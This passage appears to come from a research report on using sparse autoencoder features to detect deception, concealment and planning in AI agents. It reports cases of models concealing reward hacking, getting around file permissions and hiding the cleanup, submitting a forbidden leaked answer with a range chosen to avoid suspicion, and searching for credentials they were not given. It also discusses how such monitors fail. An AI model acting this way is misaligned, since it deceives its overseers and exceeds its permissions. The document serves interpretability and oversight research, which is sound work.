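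Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses improved accuracy and five reduced it. Of the six hypotheses from summaries, only the one about Germany helped. The foreign-language hypothesis had worked well for the language models, but several of the pairs shown to people contained no foreign language.

These numbers are too small to rank individual hypotheses. The 277 responses average about 15 per hypothesis, and participants gave around half of those before seeing the hypothesis. That leaves roughly eight responses per hypothesis from participants who had seen it, and someone tossing a coin would get at least six out of eight right about 14% of the time.

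The deception hypothesis described an agent that proposes peace just before it attacks, and a reader can't see this in a 250-token passage if the attack comes later. The most successful SAE hypotheses concerned things visible in a sentence or two, such as royal titles. A test with short passages will therefore favour features for style over features for intent, even if both have accurate labels.

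Finally, the team put ten Meta-Feature hypotheses into the system prompt of an untrained model, and its average score rose 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a t-statistic of 2.91 and a p-value of 0.006, with ten games played with the hypotheses and ten without. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, ten games per group would produce a t-statistic of only about 2.1, which is borderline significant, and the reported value would match 20 games per group. The model also received all ten hypotheses together, so the result can't show which of them helped.

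### Concealing and confessing replies

The Diplomacy search wasn't designed to find concealment. An independent researcher tried a more direct comparison in a small, informal study that was not peer-reviewed. It used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this from users. In each of the 3,573 pairs of chat replies in the data, both replies answered the same prompt, but one concealed the model's objective and the other confessed to it.

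The researcher averaged the activations over each reply, passed the average through an SAE with 65,536 features, and compared the two groups. The study reports that 43 features were significantly more active on the concealing replies after a Bonferroni correction. However, one of the five features given as examples has a p-value of 0.0000045, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00000076.

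The two features the researcher examined closely don't look like features for concealment. One was active on stock phrases in which an AI describes itself as a helpful assistant. The other was active on replies that opened by praising the question and then became vague. These are ways of avoiding a question, but a model could use the same words when it isn't concealing anything.

This kind of result was likely because the model received only the reply, without the prompt or the earlier conversation, so its activations couldn't reflect what the user had asked. When the researcher included the whole conversation in the average, the difference disappeared. The researcher takes this as evidence that the signal is in the reply. But the difference could also have been diluted, because both versions have the same prompt and averaging over many identical tokens makes any difference smaller.

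A comparison with the original Llama model was more helpful. One feature distinguished the replies only in the specially trained model, so the wording alone can't explain the difference. Another distinguished them even more strongly in the original model, which had never learned to hide the objective, so that feature probably responds to the text itself. Running the same comparison on an unmodified model is an easy way to remove such features from a shortlist.

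### What else differs between the two sets

Contrasting two sets of texts finds every feature that differs between them, whatever the reason. If the deceptive transcripts are shorter, more cheerful or mostly about email, features for length, cheerfulness or email will rank highly alongside any feature for deception.

Tone is a particular problem for agents, because most of their lies are claims of success. Suppose a feature for good news has an activity of 8 on reports of success and 1 on reports of failure. If 90% of the lies and 50% of the honest reports claim success, its averages are

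lies: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3

honest reports: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5.

The feature doesn't respond to honesty at all, even though it looks like a strong candidate. The difference disappears if the team compares only lies and honest reports that claim success, because the feature averages 8 on both.

The dishonest and honest versions of the invented log from the first section have the same tone, but comparing them would still single out a feature for changes to test files. Adding a third log to the comparison solves this problem.

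| What the agent does | Test file changed | Claims a fix | Conceals something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the test and claims a fix | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edits the test and admits it | Yes | No | No |
| Fixes the date code and reports it | No | Yes | No |

A concealment feature should be active on the reply in the first log but not in the other two. A feature that fits this pattern might still be specific to software tests, so the team needs similar sets of three logs from other kinds of tasks, such as managing email, where an agent deletes the wrong messages.

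The team could also split the honest reports into long and short ones, or into successes and failures, and rank the features again. Neither split should involve deception, so any candidate that scores as well on these splits as it did on deception is probably responding to length or outcome. Anthropic used a similar control when it steered Opus 4.8 away from awareness of being evaluated. Directions built from unrelated sentences, such as ones about a train arriving or leaving, shifted the model's behaviour the same way, though usually by less.

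### A shortlist of 100 features

For the 10,000-transcript set described earlier, the selection might go as follows. The counts are invented.

| Step | Features left |
|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 262,144 |
| Active in the agent's own turns on at least 20 different tasks | 60,000 |
| More active on lies than on honest reports of the same task, after correction for chance | 400 |
| Not explained by length, tone or outcome | 120 |
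| Same result on tasks not used for selection | 70 |

The tasks in the last step should be separate from the ones reserved for testing labels. Otherwise, the features would be tested on the same tasks they were selected for doing well on. At the 5% significance level, about six of 120 useless features would pass this step by luck.

The first filter removes features that are active on only one or two tasks, so it could remove a real feature for a rare behaviour such as equivocation. The team can recover some of these features with synthetic pairs. It should also add about 30 features found by reading individual transcripts, including factual ones like "missing attachment". To find features that may help produce an action, Anthropic sometimes used *gradient attribution*, which estimates how much a small change in each feature would affect the model's output. This method is approximate but much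 faster than steering thousands of features one at a time.

Finally, the team should add 20 random features that are active as often as the shortlisted ones, without telling the explainer or the reviewers which ones are random. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people see patterns even in random directions. If the random features also receive labels about scheming and secrecy, the shortlist has biased the explainer toward such labels.

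## How much context the explainer needs

The shortlist in the previous section has about 120 features, including the random ones. The explainer must write a label for each, but the standard pipeline gives it very little text. Paulo and colleagues used windows of 32 tokens, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the active token and up to 32 tokens before it. That is enough to label a feature that responds to the names of months, but an intent feature may need more context because the fact that makes a statement a lie can fall outside the window.

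Longer passages haven't helped much so far. When Paulo and colleagues varied passage length, the label scores barely changed. But they had run the text through the model 256 tokens at a time, so no feature could respond to anything further back. They expected their pipeline to do badly on features active over longer contexts and left these for later work.

Their figures suggest that some features need more than 256 tokens of text before they become active. The share of features that never fired fell from 15% to 5% when the model read 1,024 tokens at a time instead of 256. Up to a tenth of the features may therefore need the longer text, though some of the difference may be luck.

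*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE in which each feature learns its own timescale. Fast features responded to nearby words, while slow ones followed the broader subject of the text. With such an SAE, researchers could give the explainer more context for the slower features. But the labelling test used contexts of 1,024 tokens, and an agent transcript can be about 50 times as long.

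### Facts far back in the log

Many statements are deceptive only because of an earlier instruction, promise or discovery. "I haven't contacted the supplier" is a lie if the agent emailed the supplier 20,000 tokens ago, and true otherwise.

If the team has recorded activations with the full transcript in context, the model's features can reflect that email. The explainer gets only 32 tokens, which don't include the email, so it will base its label on something else the passages share. It might produce "statements about contacting businesses", and that label could score well because the scoring model gets the same short passages.

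### Words that came from a tool

Suppose an agent opens a company's fraud policy and then writes an ordinary summary of it. A fraud feature may stay active on the agent's sentences because the model is still processing the subject. The role mask correctly marks those tokens as the agent's, but a short window cuts off the policy. The explainer then receives harmless sentences on which a fraud feature is active and may label the feature as a sign of the agent's hidden bad intent.

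It is just as easy to give the explainer too little context. If a window starts halfway through a tool output and has no role tags, the explainer can mistake the output for the agent's own words. Each passage should include its role tags and a note of which tool output the agent read last.

Tags can't show whether a feature responds to what the agent read or to what it is doing. Researchers can test this by changing the wording of the tool output but not its facts. If a database returns a forbidden answer in a column called "correct_answer", they can rename the column "value" and run the model again. If the feature becomes inactive, it was probably responding to the column's name.

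### Facts that nobody wrote down

Parts of the environment state, such as whether a backup ran, may never appear in the transcript. These facts can't directly affect the model's activations, because the model has read only the transcript, but they can still determine whether a statement is true.

Suppose a backup tool reports success even though the disk was full, and the agent tells the user that the backup is complete. The statement is false, but the agent isn't lying. An explainer given the information about the disk might label the feature "false reassurance". The explainer should therefore receive only what the agent had seen by that point.

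Sometimes the log does contain the missing fact, but far from the active tokens. In one early Mythos Preview session that Anthropic examined, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way around the restriction. It designed the workaround to remove itself and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. A feature for strategic manipulation was active during the clean-up. Anthropic accepts that the reason in the comment is technically plausible. An explainer that saw only the comment would probably accept that reason, because the clean-up looks like a cover-up only if you know that the model lacked permission.

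### The leaked answer

A second cover-up in Anthropic's system card involves both an early instruction and a revealing tool output. An early version of the model was given a task and told not to read the database records containing the answer. While debugging something unrelated, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results.

The model didn't disclose this. It submitted the leaked figure as its answer and widened the confidence interval around it, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

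| Moment | Labels of the active features |
|---|---|
| The model writes the over-broad search | Nothing concerning |
| The answer appears | Cheating; having privileged information |
| The model notes that it now has the data | Point of no return |
| It reasons that the leak was unintentional | Rationalising theft; "just following orders" |
| It chooses the interval | Avoiding suspicion; strategic manipulation |

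Anthropic takes the first row as a sign that the search was an accident. That is plausible, but inactive features are weak evidence of innocence, since most of the deception features in the Secret Agenda study stayed inactive during plain lies.

The features can't have been responding to the prohibition alone, because the model already had it in context when it wrote the search. They may have responded to the change in the model's situation when the answer arrived, but the text changed too. The model then wrote openly about having seen the answer and about how its interval would look, and a reader could guess from this reasoning that something was wrong. If the agent had written less, the explainer would have had far less evidence to use.

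### One passage in four windows

This invented example borrows from that episode. An agent has to estimate a factory's defect rate from sensor readings.

| Token | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | User | An instruction not to open the inspection records, because the user will check the estimate against them |
| 38,200 | Tool output | Results of a search for badly formatted dates, including an inspection record that gives the defect rate as 3.72% |
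| 41,600 | Agent, reasoning | A decision to report 3.7%, with a range of 3.3% to 4.1%, because that looks about right for this much data |

A feature is strongly active on the words "looks about right", which come 3,400 tokens after the search results and 40,700 tokens after the prohibition. The label depends on how much of that earlier text the explainer is given.

| What the explainer sees | A label it might write |
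|---|---|
| 32 tokens | Numerical estimates with ranges |
| 256 tokens | Choosing a margin of error that looks reasonable |
| 4,096 tokens | Reporting figures found in a database |
| 256 tokens, role tags and a state summary | Passing off a forbidden answer as the agent's own estimate |

A longer window can produce a worse label, as the third label shows. Its window includes the search results but not the prohibition, so the agent seems to have looked up a number and used it, which is usually what a good agent does.

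The *state summary* in the last row is a short account of the earlier events that matter. It might read: "At token 900, the user told the agent not to open the inspection records. At token 38,200, a search for date errors returned one of those records, with a defect rate of 3.72%. The agent has not mentioned this to the user." Someone has to read everything since token 38,200 to know that the last sentence is true, because it doesn't appear anywhere in the transcript.

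In practice, the explainer would see about 40 passages from different tasks. This helps with the first two labels, because email and shopping tasks won't contain margins of error. But the short windows might then share only a cautious tone, and the label could become "considering how something will look".

### Ways to supply the missing context

The table compares how much text the explainer reads for a feature that has 40 passages, assuming that each state summary takes 300 tokens and each search for earlier steps returns 600.

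| Method | Tokens per feature | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 32-token windows | 1,280 | Miss almost all of the history |
| 4,096-token windows | 163,840 | Miss older facts and bury the active words |
| Everything up to token 41,600 | 1,664,000 | Far too much text for most prompts |
| 256-token windows with state summaries | 22,240 | The summary may omit or invent a fact |
| 256-token windows with retrieved steps | 34,240 | The search may return the wrong steps |
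| An explainer that can query the log | Varies | Expensive, and it may lose track |

Longer windows are the simplest option, but Paulo and colleagues point out that they require either fewer examples or a more powerful and expensive explainer. Fewer examples make it harder to separate what the feature responds to from the details of a particular task.

Another possibility is to record one activation per passage instead of one per token. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes SAEs that do this for 128-token passages. The explainer is prompted for a general pattern, such as topic, style or intent, and instructed not to search for a trigger word. The evaluation also records whether a rule about surface wording could explain the examples. Passage-level activations suit intent features better than marking individual tokens, but a 128-token passage wouldn't include either of the earlier events in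 the factory example.

**State summaries** would require a language model to read all 500 million tokens in the 10,000-transcript set, but only once, because every feature could use the results. The model should write a list of dated entries for each transcript, so that a program can remove everything after the active token. The model should not be shown which tokens are active, or it might choose facts to fit them.

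Yan and colleagues used a similar method to study whole Diplomacy games. A language model, prompted to copy the exact text of the agent's messages and diary entries, reduced each game from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000. Copying instructions exactly is also a good idea, because a paraphrase can easily change what the user prohibited. Forty summaries of that length would still total 400,000 tokens, so the explainer should receive only the entries relevant to each passage.

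The most common failure is that the summariser leaves out the instruction at token 900, because when it reads that instruction, nothing marks it as more important than the ones about file names and report format.

**Retrieval** means searching the log for earlier steps related to the passage. Most search tools match similar wording or subjects, so a search based on a sentence about a range that looks right would probably return the agent's other statistics, not an instruction about inspection records. Retrieval also can't find something that never happened, such as the agent telling the user about the leak. Including every user instruction by default solves only the first problem.

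A slower approach uses the feature's activity to find the relevant steps. Researchers remove one earlier step at a time, run the model again, and keep the steps whose removal changes the activity most. With 60 earlier steps, this takes 60 extra runs per passage. The log may also make little sense once a step is missing.

**An explainer that can query the log** could search for the prohibition, check whether the agent disclosed the leak, and follow other leads. The closest published cost comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne, whose agent ran experiments on features instead of searching transcripts. It cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times what Paulo and colleagues paid, but labeling 120 features at that rate would cost only about $47 to $204. A greater risk than the cost is that the explainer may find one incriminating event and stop looking for other explanations.

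For a shortlist of this size, state summaries with role tags seem the best default. The team could use the querying explainer only for features where adding the summary changes the label.

### When the explainer writes the story

A more serious problem with all of these methods is that the explainer can base its label on the transcript alone, without using the activations. If it reads about an agent that sees a forbidden answer and keeps quiet about it, it will probably write a label about cheating, whatever the feature does.

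Something like this may have happened in the Diplomacy study. The prompt that turned summaries into hypotheses included "Increasing Deception" as an example of a name, and a sample description of an agent with a defiant tone that issued ultimatums and rejected demands. The resulting hypotheses included "Increasing Diplomatic Deception" and another about the same defiant tone and behavior. The agent may really have behaved this way, but the similarity suggests that the language model copied from its instructions. In the small test with human readers, both hypotheses made people less accurate.

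To measure the problem, researchers can give the explainer the same passages and state summaries but mark the tokens on which a random feature is active. Adding random features to the shortlist is a different test, because those features come with their own passages, which may not suggest intent or planning as the original ones do.

The random feature must be active in most of the passages, so it will often be a common one, such as a feature for commas. The explainer may recognise that pattern and not be fooled. A harder version of the test moves the marks to randomly chosen words the agent wrote.

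Suppose the explainer writes labels about concealment for 40 of 50 candidate features. If it still does so for 34 of the 50 when the marks are random, most of those labels probably came from the story. If it does so for only 3, the activations are influencing the labels.

The team can also make the summaries less leading by writing "The agent has not mentioned this" instead of "The agent hid this". Honest passages need summaries as detailed as those for dishonest ones, or the explainer could learn to associate long summaries with dishonesty. The most useful honest passages come from runs in which the agent also saw the forbidden answer but told the user about it.

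### Changing only the early instruction

A good state summary can help the explainer guess that a feature depends on the prohibition. Researchers can test this guess by changing the prohibition and running the model again.

In the factory example, they would replace the instruction at token 900 with one of the same length that allows the agent to use the inspection records. They would leave every other word unchanged, including the agent's sentence, and measure the feature at token 41,600. In the edited version, the agent is allowed to use the 3.72% figure. Apart from tiny rounding differences, any change in the feature's activity must come from the edit.

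The edit might also affect the feature for reasons unrelated to permission, so a third version changes an unimportant instruction, such as the format of the report. The results for three features might look like this invented example.

| Feature | Original | Inspection records allowed | Report format changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 1.4 | 11.7 |
| B | 12.0 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| C | 12.0 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

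Feature A depends on the prohibition. Feature B doesn't seem to, so "passing off a forbidden answer" would be a bad label for it, however well it fits the story. Feature C changes just as much after the irrelevant edit, so this result gives no reason to connect it with permission.

Feature A might still represent breaking a rule rather than concealment. Researchers can test this by restoring the prohibition and inserting a message, soon after the leak, in which the agent tells the user what it saw. Feature A should then become much less active at token 41,600 if it represents concealment, but not if it represents having seen forbidden information.

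The test can also miss a real concealment feature. If the agent wrote at token 38,500 that it wasn't supposed to see this record, the prohibition is still in the transcript after the edit. Researchers have to change any such later mentions too, or choose transcripts without them. The leaked-answer episode would be difficult because the model discussed the leak in its reasoning.

In the edited transcript, the model reads a sentence that it might never have written if it had been given permission to use the records. To see whether the feature is also active when the model makes its own choice, researchers can let it continue from token 38,200 several times under each instruction. This can't replace the fixed-text version, because the continuations will use different words.

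Each edited run gives the activity of every feature in the dictionary. If each passage came around token 41,600, testing 40 passages with three edits each would take about 5 million tokens, or 1% of the full transcript set. The passages should come from at least 20 tasks, since a feature might depend only on this particular prohibition.

### Labelling features with almost no context

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, did the opposite and removed nearly all the context. Their agent, DAFI, can collect evidence without scanning a corpus. It puts each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary after a start-of-text marker and records whether the token activates the feature. The agent then writes a label, tests it and revises it for up to ten rounds.

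To test a label, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar ones that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates it and B is the share of the second group that doesn't, the input score is

S = 2AB / (A + B).

This score is low if either share is low, so a label can't rate well just by being very broad. The table gives the results for 100 features. SAGE is an earlier labelling agent.

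| Method | A | B | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 84.6% | 72.8% | 78.3% |
| DAFI, starting from Neuronpedia's examples | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DAFI, starting from single tokens | 84.8% | 92.6% | 88.5% |

The headline score of 91.4% matches the score from the run that started with Neuronpedia's corpus examples. Labels based on single tokens scored almost as well, and the remaining gap is in A. They were good at excluding similar text but missed more of the text that activates the feature, as one might expect with so little context. The comparison with SAGE probably favors DAFI, because DAFI used this same score to guide its revisions and choose the best round.

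Labelling one feature with DAFI took an average of 0.59 million input tokens, compared with 4.72 million for scanning Neuronpedia's corpus. Labelling 100 features took 86% more input tokens than the corpus scan, because DAFI ran separate follow-up probes for each feature.

DAFI also describes what a feature makes the model write. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. For 71% of the 215 features with good descriptions of both what activates them and what they promote, the two descriptions had different meanings, so a label for what activates a feature often doesn't describe its effect.

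Liu and colleagues report that this method found a feature that needs a little preceding context. No single token activated the feature on its own, but 39 tokens, including "soundness" and "flawless", did when the agent put "Despite" in front of them. The feature seems to need a contrast, which one word can set up.

Recognizing a prohibition, a leak and a silence requires much more context. DAFI used follow-up probes for only 5 of the 100 features, and those texts averaged about four tokens. Longer histories quickly become impossible to search blindly, since there are already about 66 billion possible sequences of just two tokens. A feature that activates only after an agent has broken a rule would appear dead under this method, and test prompts would need to include the same history to confirm its label.

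However, the agent can change the text around the token it is testing, so a team could use a real transcript as that text. It could keep the first 41,599 tokens and replace only the next word to see whether the feature depends on the wording at that point. The early-instruction test keeps that wording and changes the history instead.

Single-token probing is also a quick way to check the shortlist. One scan of the vocabulary takes about 512,000 tokens, the length of ten long transcripts, and covers every feature at once. If a supposed concealment feature is strongly active on the word "secret" alone, it responds at least partly to the topic. If it is inactive on every token shown alone but active in transcripts, it is a good candidate for the slower tests.

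### An explainer with tools against the standard pipeline

Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent many of the tools a researcher would use. It could sample passages from a feature's whole range of activity, write sentences to challenge its hypothesis, and steer the model. They compared the agent with Delphi and human experts on 27 features. The embedding score measures whether a small language model represents the label as more similar to activating passages than to other passages.

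| Measure | Human experts | Agent with tools | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features on which the explainer did best | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The agent only matched the standard pipeline, though it cost much more to run. Part of the problem was that the agent often made a useful discovery early in a long run and then left it out of the final label. Letting it save notes and read them before writing the label helped. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature and then reworded the label 45 times to gain 2% on the score, without doing any more research.

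There may also be a limit to how much better explainers can raise the scores. The experts could test prompts and steer the model, and Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the experts' labels better by the study's own criteria, yet the scoring model did badly with them. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase the feature was active on, but it scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the extra conditions confused the scoring model. They consider this weak evidence for such a limit, which they attribute to many SAE features having no clean description.

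A scoring ceiling would be a bigger problem for features that depend on history. The label "passing off a forbidden answer as the agent's own estimate" has more conditions than any of the experts' labels quoted here, and nobody could apply it to a 32-token passage. A labeling agent rewarded for detection scores would learn to prefer the label "numerical estimates with ranges". The scoring model therefore needs the same role tags and state summaries as the explainer, for both honest and dishonest passages.

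## Labelling planning features

A planning feature is active before the action it helps to produce, so the best evidence for its label comes after the activation. Standard windows often miss that evidence. Some end at the active token, and Neuronpedia's 17-token windows usually include only eight tokens after it. An agent may write hundreds of tokens between forming a plan and acting on it. In the invented log from the first section, a feature for the shortcut might peak at step 6, in a sentence about date formats. An explainer given only that sentence might label the feature "date formats", because the edit to the test file comes at step 7.

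State summaries deliberately leave out everything after the token where a feature is active. Labelling planning features requires an exception to that rule, so that the summary includes what the agent does later. But many features are active before any given action, so researchers first need to decide what counts as planning.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define *latent planning* as planning that a model does without writing it out. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

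- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept, and not just as the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier text that prepares for it.

Suppose a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". If it represents "accountant" at the word "is", and that representation causes it to write "accountant" later, that is forward planning. If the same representation causes it to choose "an" instead of "a", that is backward planning.

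A model completing "The capital of Texas" might represent "Austin" early and later write it. But it can write the next word, "is", without representing the answer, so this example probably involves no backward planning.

Both conditions require causal evidence. A model isn't necessarily planning just because a probe can predict its future words from its activations, though earlier studies often treated this as sufficient. For example, a probe could easily predict the output of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting in twos takes no planning.

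### Planning a word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input instead of reproducing the input. They then traced how the transcoders' features influenced one another and the model's next word.

All five models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Only the largest did as well on "an", and the two smallest always chose "a". The weaker models could often produce the right answer but didn't choose the article to match it. In a similar task about counting dogs, some wrote "there are 1 dog".

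The researchers looked for planning features among those active on the last word of the prompt. A feature qualified if it promoted the planned word or if that word appeared in at least five of the ten examples that activated the feature most strongly. Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had previously got it right. Multiplying their activity by five made the models more likely to write "an" where they had previously failed to, while doing the same to random features did not. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write by default.

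The models planned less when completing rhyming couplets. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line with a different rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a feature for "rabbit" shaped the whole line that ended in that word.

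The most important result for labelling is that the planning features seemed to represent only the planned word. The "accountant" feature is also active on ordinary text about accountants, so an explainer reading its strongest examples would correctly label it "accountants". That label can't show when the feature is being used for planning, so researchers need to record what a feature represents separately from the evidence that it is active before the model acts.

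### From words to tool calls

Agents also prepare for later actions. An agent that intends to edit a protected file may first request write access, just as a model writes "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Preparatory steps like this are a good place to look for backward planning.

The comparison has limits. If an agent writes its plan down, its later activations may simply reflect the written plan. The agent may also have to change its plan when it receives tool outputs that it couldn't predict. And a hidden goal may never produce a single telltale word that researchers could trace back from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request, but note that little past work has done this.

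The models Hanna and Ameisen studied rarely planned several tokens ahead, but modern agents may plan more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could encourage planning, because the model has to continue from its own earlier output.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also reports limited foresight. It used probes to predict tokens up to eight positions ahead in a model's written reasoning. On tasks without a regular structure, the probes' top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. This method may underestimate planning, since an agent can intend to run the tests without having settled on the exact words.

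The decision to use a tool may form much earlier. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probes reached an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. Steering along the average difference in activations between calling a tool and not calling one changed 11% to 79% of decisions at the strongest settings. In one case, a user asked for a song, and the steered model set the volume to 100 because the only tool available was a volume control.

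However, the probes may have detected whether any of the tools suited the request, rather than a decision about whether to call one. The requests and tools differed between examples, so a probe could do well from this information alone. Steering the model toward "a suitable tool is available" could also make it call a tool.

*Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, found that in models that can choose not to act, the decision becomes readable only late in the reasoning. It also warns that activations recorded after the reasoning may contain information copied from the written explanation. Researchers should therefore record features at several points between the last tool output and the next action.

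### Predicting tool calls from SAE features

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) looked for SAE features that predict an agent's next tool call. They divided multi-step tasks from Nvidia's Nemotron function-calling dataset into *decision points*. At each one, the model under study reads everything before the agent's next turn. The dataset's correct next action determines whether a tool is needed.

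They ran this text through GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B and averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens. They passed the averages from several layers through SAEs and trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to rate the risk of the next call as low, medium or high. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the raw activations.

| Accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
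|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, SAE features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed, raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk, SAE features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk, raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |

Always giving the more common answer would score about 51% on whether a tool is needed, so the SAE features contain useful information. The risk results are less impressive than they look, because always answering "low" would score 88.8% and 86.7% on the examples used to test the SAE probes.

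*Macro-F1* is a fairer measure for risk, since it combines missed cases and false alarms for each risk level and gives the three levels equal weight. The SAE probes scored 0.70 for GPT-OSS and 0.67 for Gemma, while the raw-activation probes scored 0.80 and 0.86. The paper's main text gives 0.64 and 0.62 for the SAE probes, but its tables of right and wrong predictions match the higher figures in its appendix.

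Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that raw activations generally gave better predictions on this dataset. They prefer SAE features because a reviewer can see which ones caused a warning, but this helps only if the labels are informative.

### Why the best features were about numbers and punctuation

Some of the most predictive features had labels that don't sound like a plan to use a tool. For GPT-OSS, these included "numbers and numerical data" and "coordinates, measurements". For Gemma, they included "punctuation, numbers, list sequences" and "high-freq common words, punctuation".

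The labels may be poor because an explainer wrote them from the examples that activated each feature most strongly, which can't show what the feature makes the model do. This matters because 13 of the 20 most predictive GPT-OSS features came from the last of the six layers studied, the one closest to the model's output. For example, a feature that responds to numbers might also promote the start of a calculator call.

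Alternatively, the labels may be accurate, and the features may predict tool use without representing a plan. For example, requests that contain numbers often need a calculation or a financial lookup, so a feature for numbers would help predict tool use.

Averaging before applying the SAE also favours features that are active on many tokens. Suppose the value entering ReLU for one feature is 20 on a single token and −1 on the other 31. Applied to each token separately, the SAE would show strong activity on that one token. But the average is

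(20 − 31) / 32 ≈ −0.34,

which ReLU sets to zero. A planning feature that is active briefly could disappear this way, while a punctuation feature that is moderately active throughout would remain.

The probe's performance on missed tool calls favours the second explanation. When GPT-OSS failed to call a tool it needed, the probe still indicated that a tool was needed about 75% of the time, compared with 74% for all steps that needed a tool in the main test. If the probe detected the model's intention, it should have indicated a need much less often when the model wasn't about to call a tool. These figures come from separate tests, but they suggest that the probe detects whether the task requires a tool, regardless of what the model is about to do. Tatsat and Shater recommend the probe mainly for catching missed calls, and it could be useful for that.

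One of the worked examples shows another possible shortcut. In a 16-step financial conversation, the probe predicted a tool call on only seven steps, each the first after a new request. A feature that detects whether the text ends with a user's request or a tool's output could produce the same pattern. A second conversation, about buying Bitcoin, fits this pattern less closely.

The risk features may be responding to topics too. Gemma's most predictive ones concern passwords and logging in, and the high-risk category includes tools for changing passwords and registering users. In a trading task from another benchmark, the GPT-OSS risk probe rated all five steps as high risk, although two of them only looked up information.

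Tatsat and Shater also set the top features to zero at ten decision points per model. Zeroing five features changed three of GPT-OSS's ten predictions, and zeroing 10 or 20 changed four. Zeroing 200 features changed only one of Gemma's ten predictions. Zeroing random features had almost no effect.

But this experiment tested only the probe. Removing features that a linear probe weights heavily is likely to change its prediction, whether or not the model uses them. Tatsat and Shater did not run the models with the features removed, and they leave testing whether the features affect tool calls to future work.

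### Persistence in the credential search

Some feature labels sound closer to planning. Anthropic reports when each feature became active in the session where Claude Mythos Preview searched for credentials it hadn't been given.

| Feature | When it was active |
|---|---|
| Security risks and data leaks | From the first intrusive search, then more strongly |
| Persisting after failure | After each of a series of errors |
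| Fallback method; changing approach | Alongside persistence, up to the most intrusive attempt |
| Discovering a reward | More strongly as the model made partial progress |

Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to complete the user's task outweighed its assessment of the risk.

The persistence feature became active between each failure and the next attempt, as one would expect of a planning feature. But the model tried again after every error, so a feature that responds to error messages would show the same pattern. There is no comparison session in which the model meets the same errors, then stops and tells the user. If the feature were equally active in such a session, "after a failed attempt" would be a better label. Anthropic did run a steering experiment on the original session, but with the feature for unsafe code.

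The features in the last three rows should also be active when an agent honestly debugs a program. They may still represent much of what the agent is planning, and the plan may be forbidden because of what the agent is looking for.

### Starting from events instead of text

Features are harder to label in robotics, because a robot's output is movement and there may be no text to read. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They identified important events without using the SAE, then looked for features that changed around those events.

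A program simplified the robot arm's path into straight lines and marked the points where the lines met. Each run had about four to seven of these points. The team grouped similar points using camera images, the robot's state and progress through the task, and kept groups that appeared in at least half of a task's runs. These groups correspond to moments such as grasping or releasing an object.

They then compared each feature's activity around an event with three patterns: a brief peak, a rise and a fall. The score for one pattern is

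s = max(0, Σ q(δ) z(t + δ)),

where t is the time of the event, z is the feature's activity, and δ runs from a few steps before the event to a few steps after. The pattern q has an average of zero and is scaled to length 1, so constant activity scores zero. The table applies the "fall" pattern to three invented features around an agent's tool call.

| Feature | 2 steps before | 1 before | Call | 1 after | 2 after | Average | Fall score |
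|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | **6.2** |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | **9.0** | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

A is the best candidate for a planning feature because it is active before the call and then stops, whereas C is active on the call itself. B would rank first by average activity, but it may only represent the subject of the task.

In a robot model called OpenVLA, this method found features that affected how often the robot succeeded, which was normally in 68% of runs. Setting the five top-ranked features to zero, one at a time, lowered the success rate by an average of 19 percentage points. Zeroing features chosen for high average activity around the events lowered it by only about four points, and zeroing random features had no clear effect.

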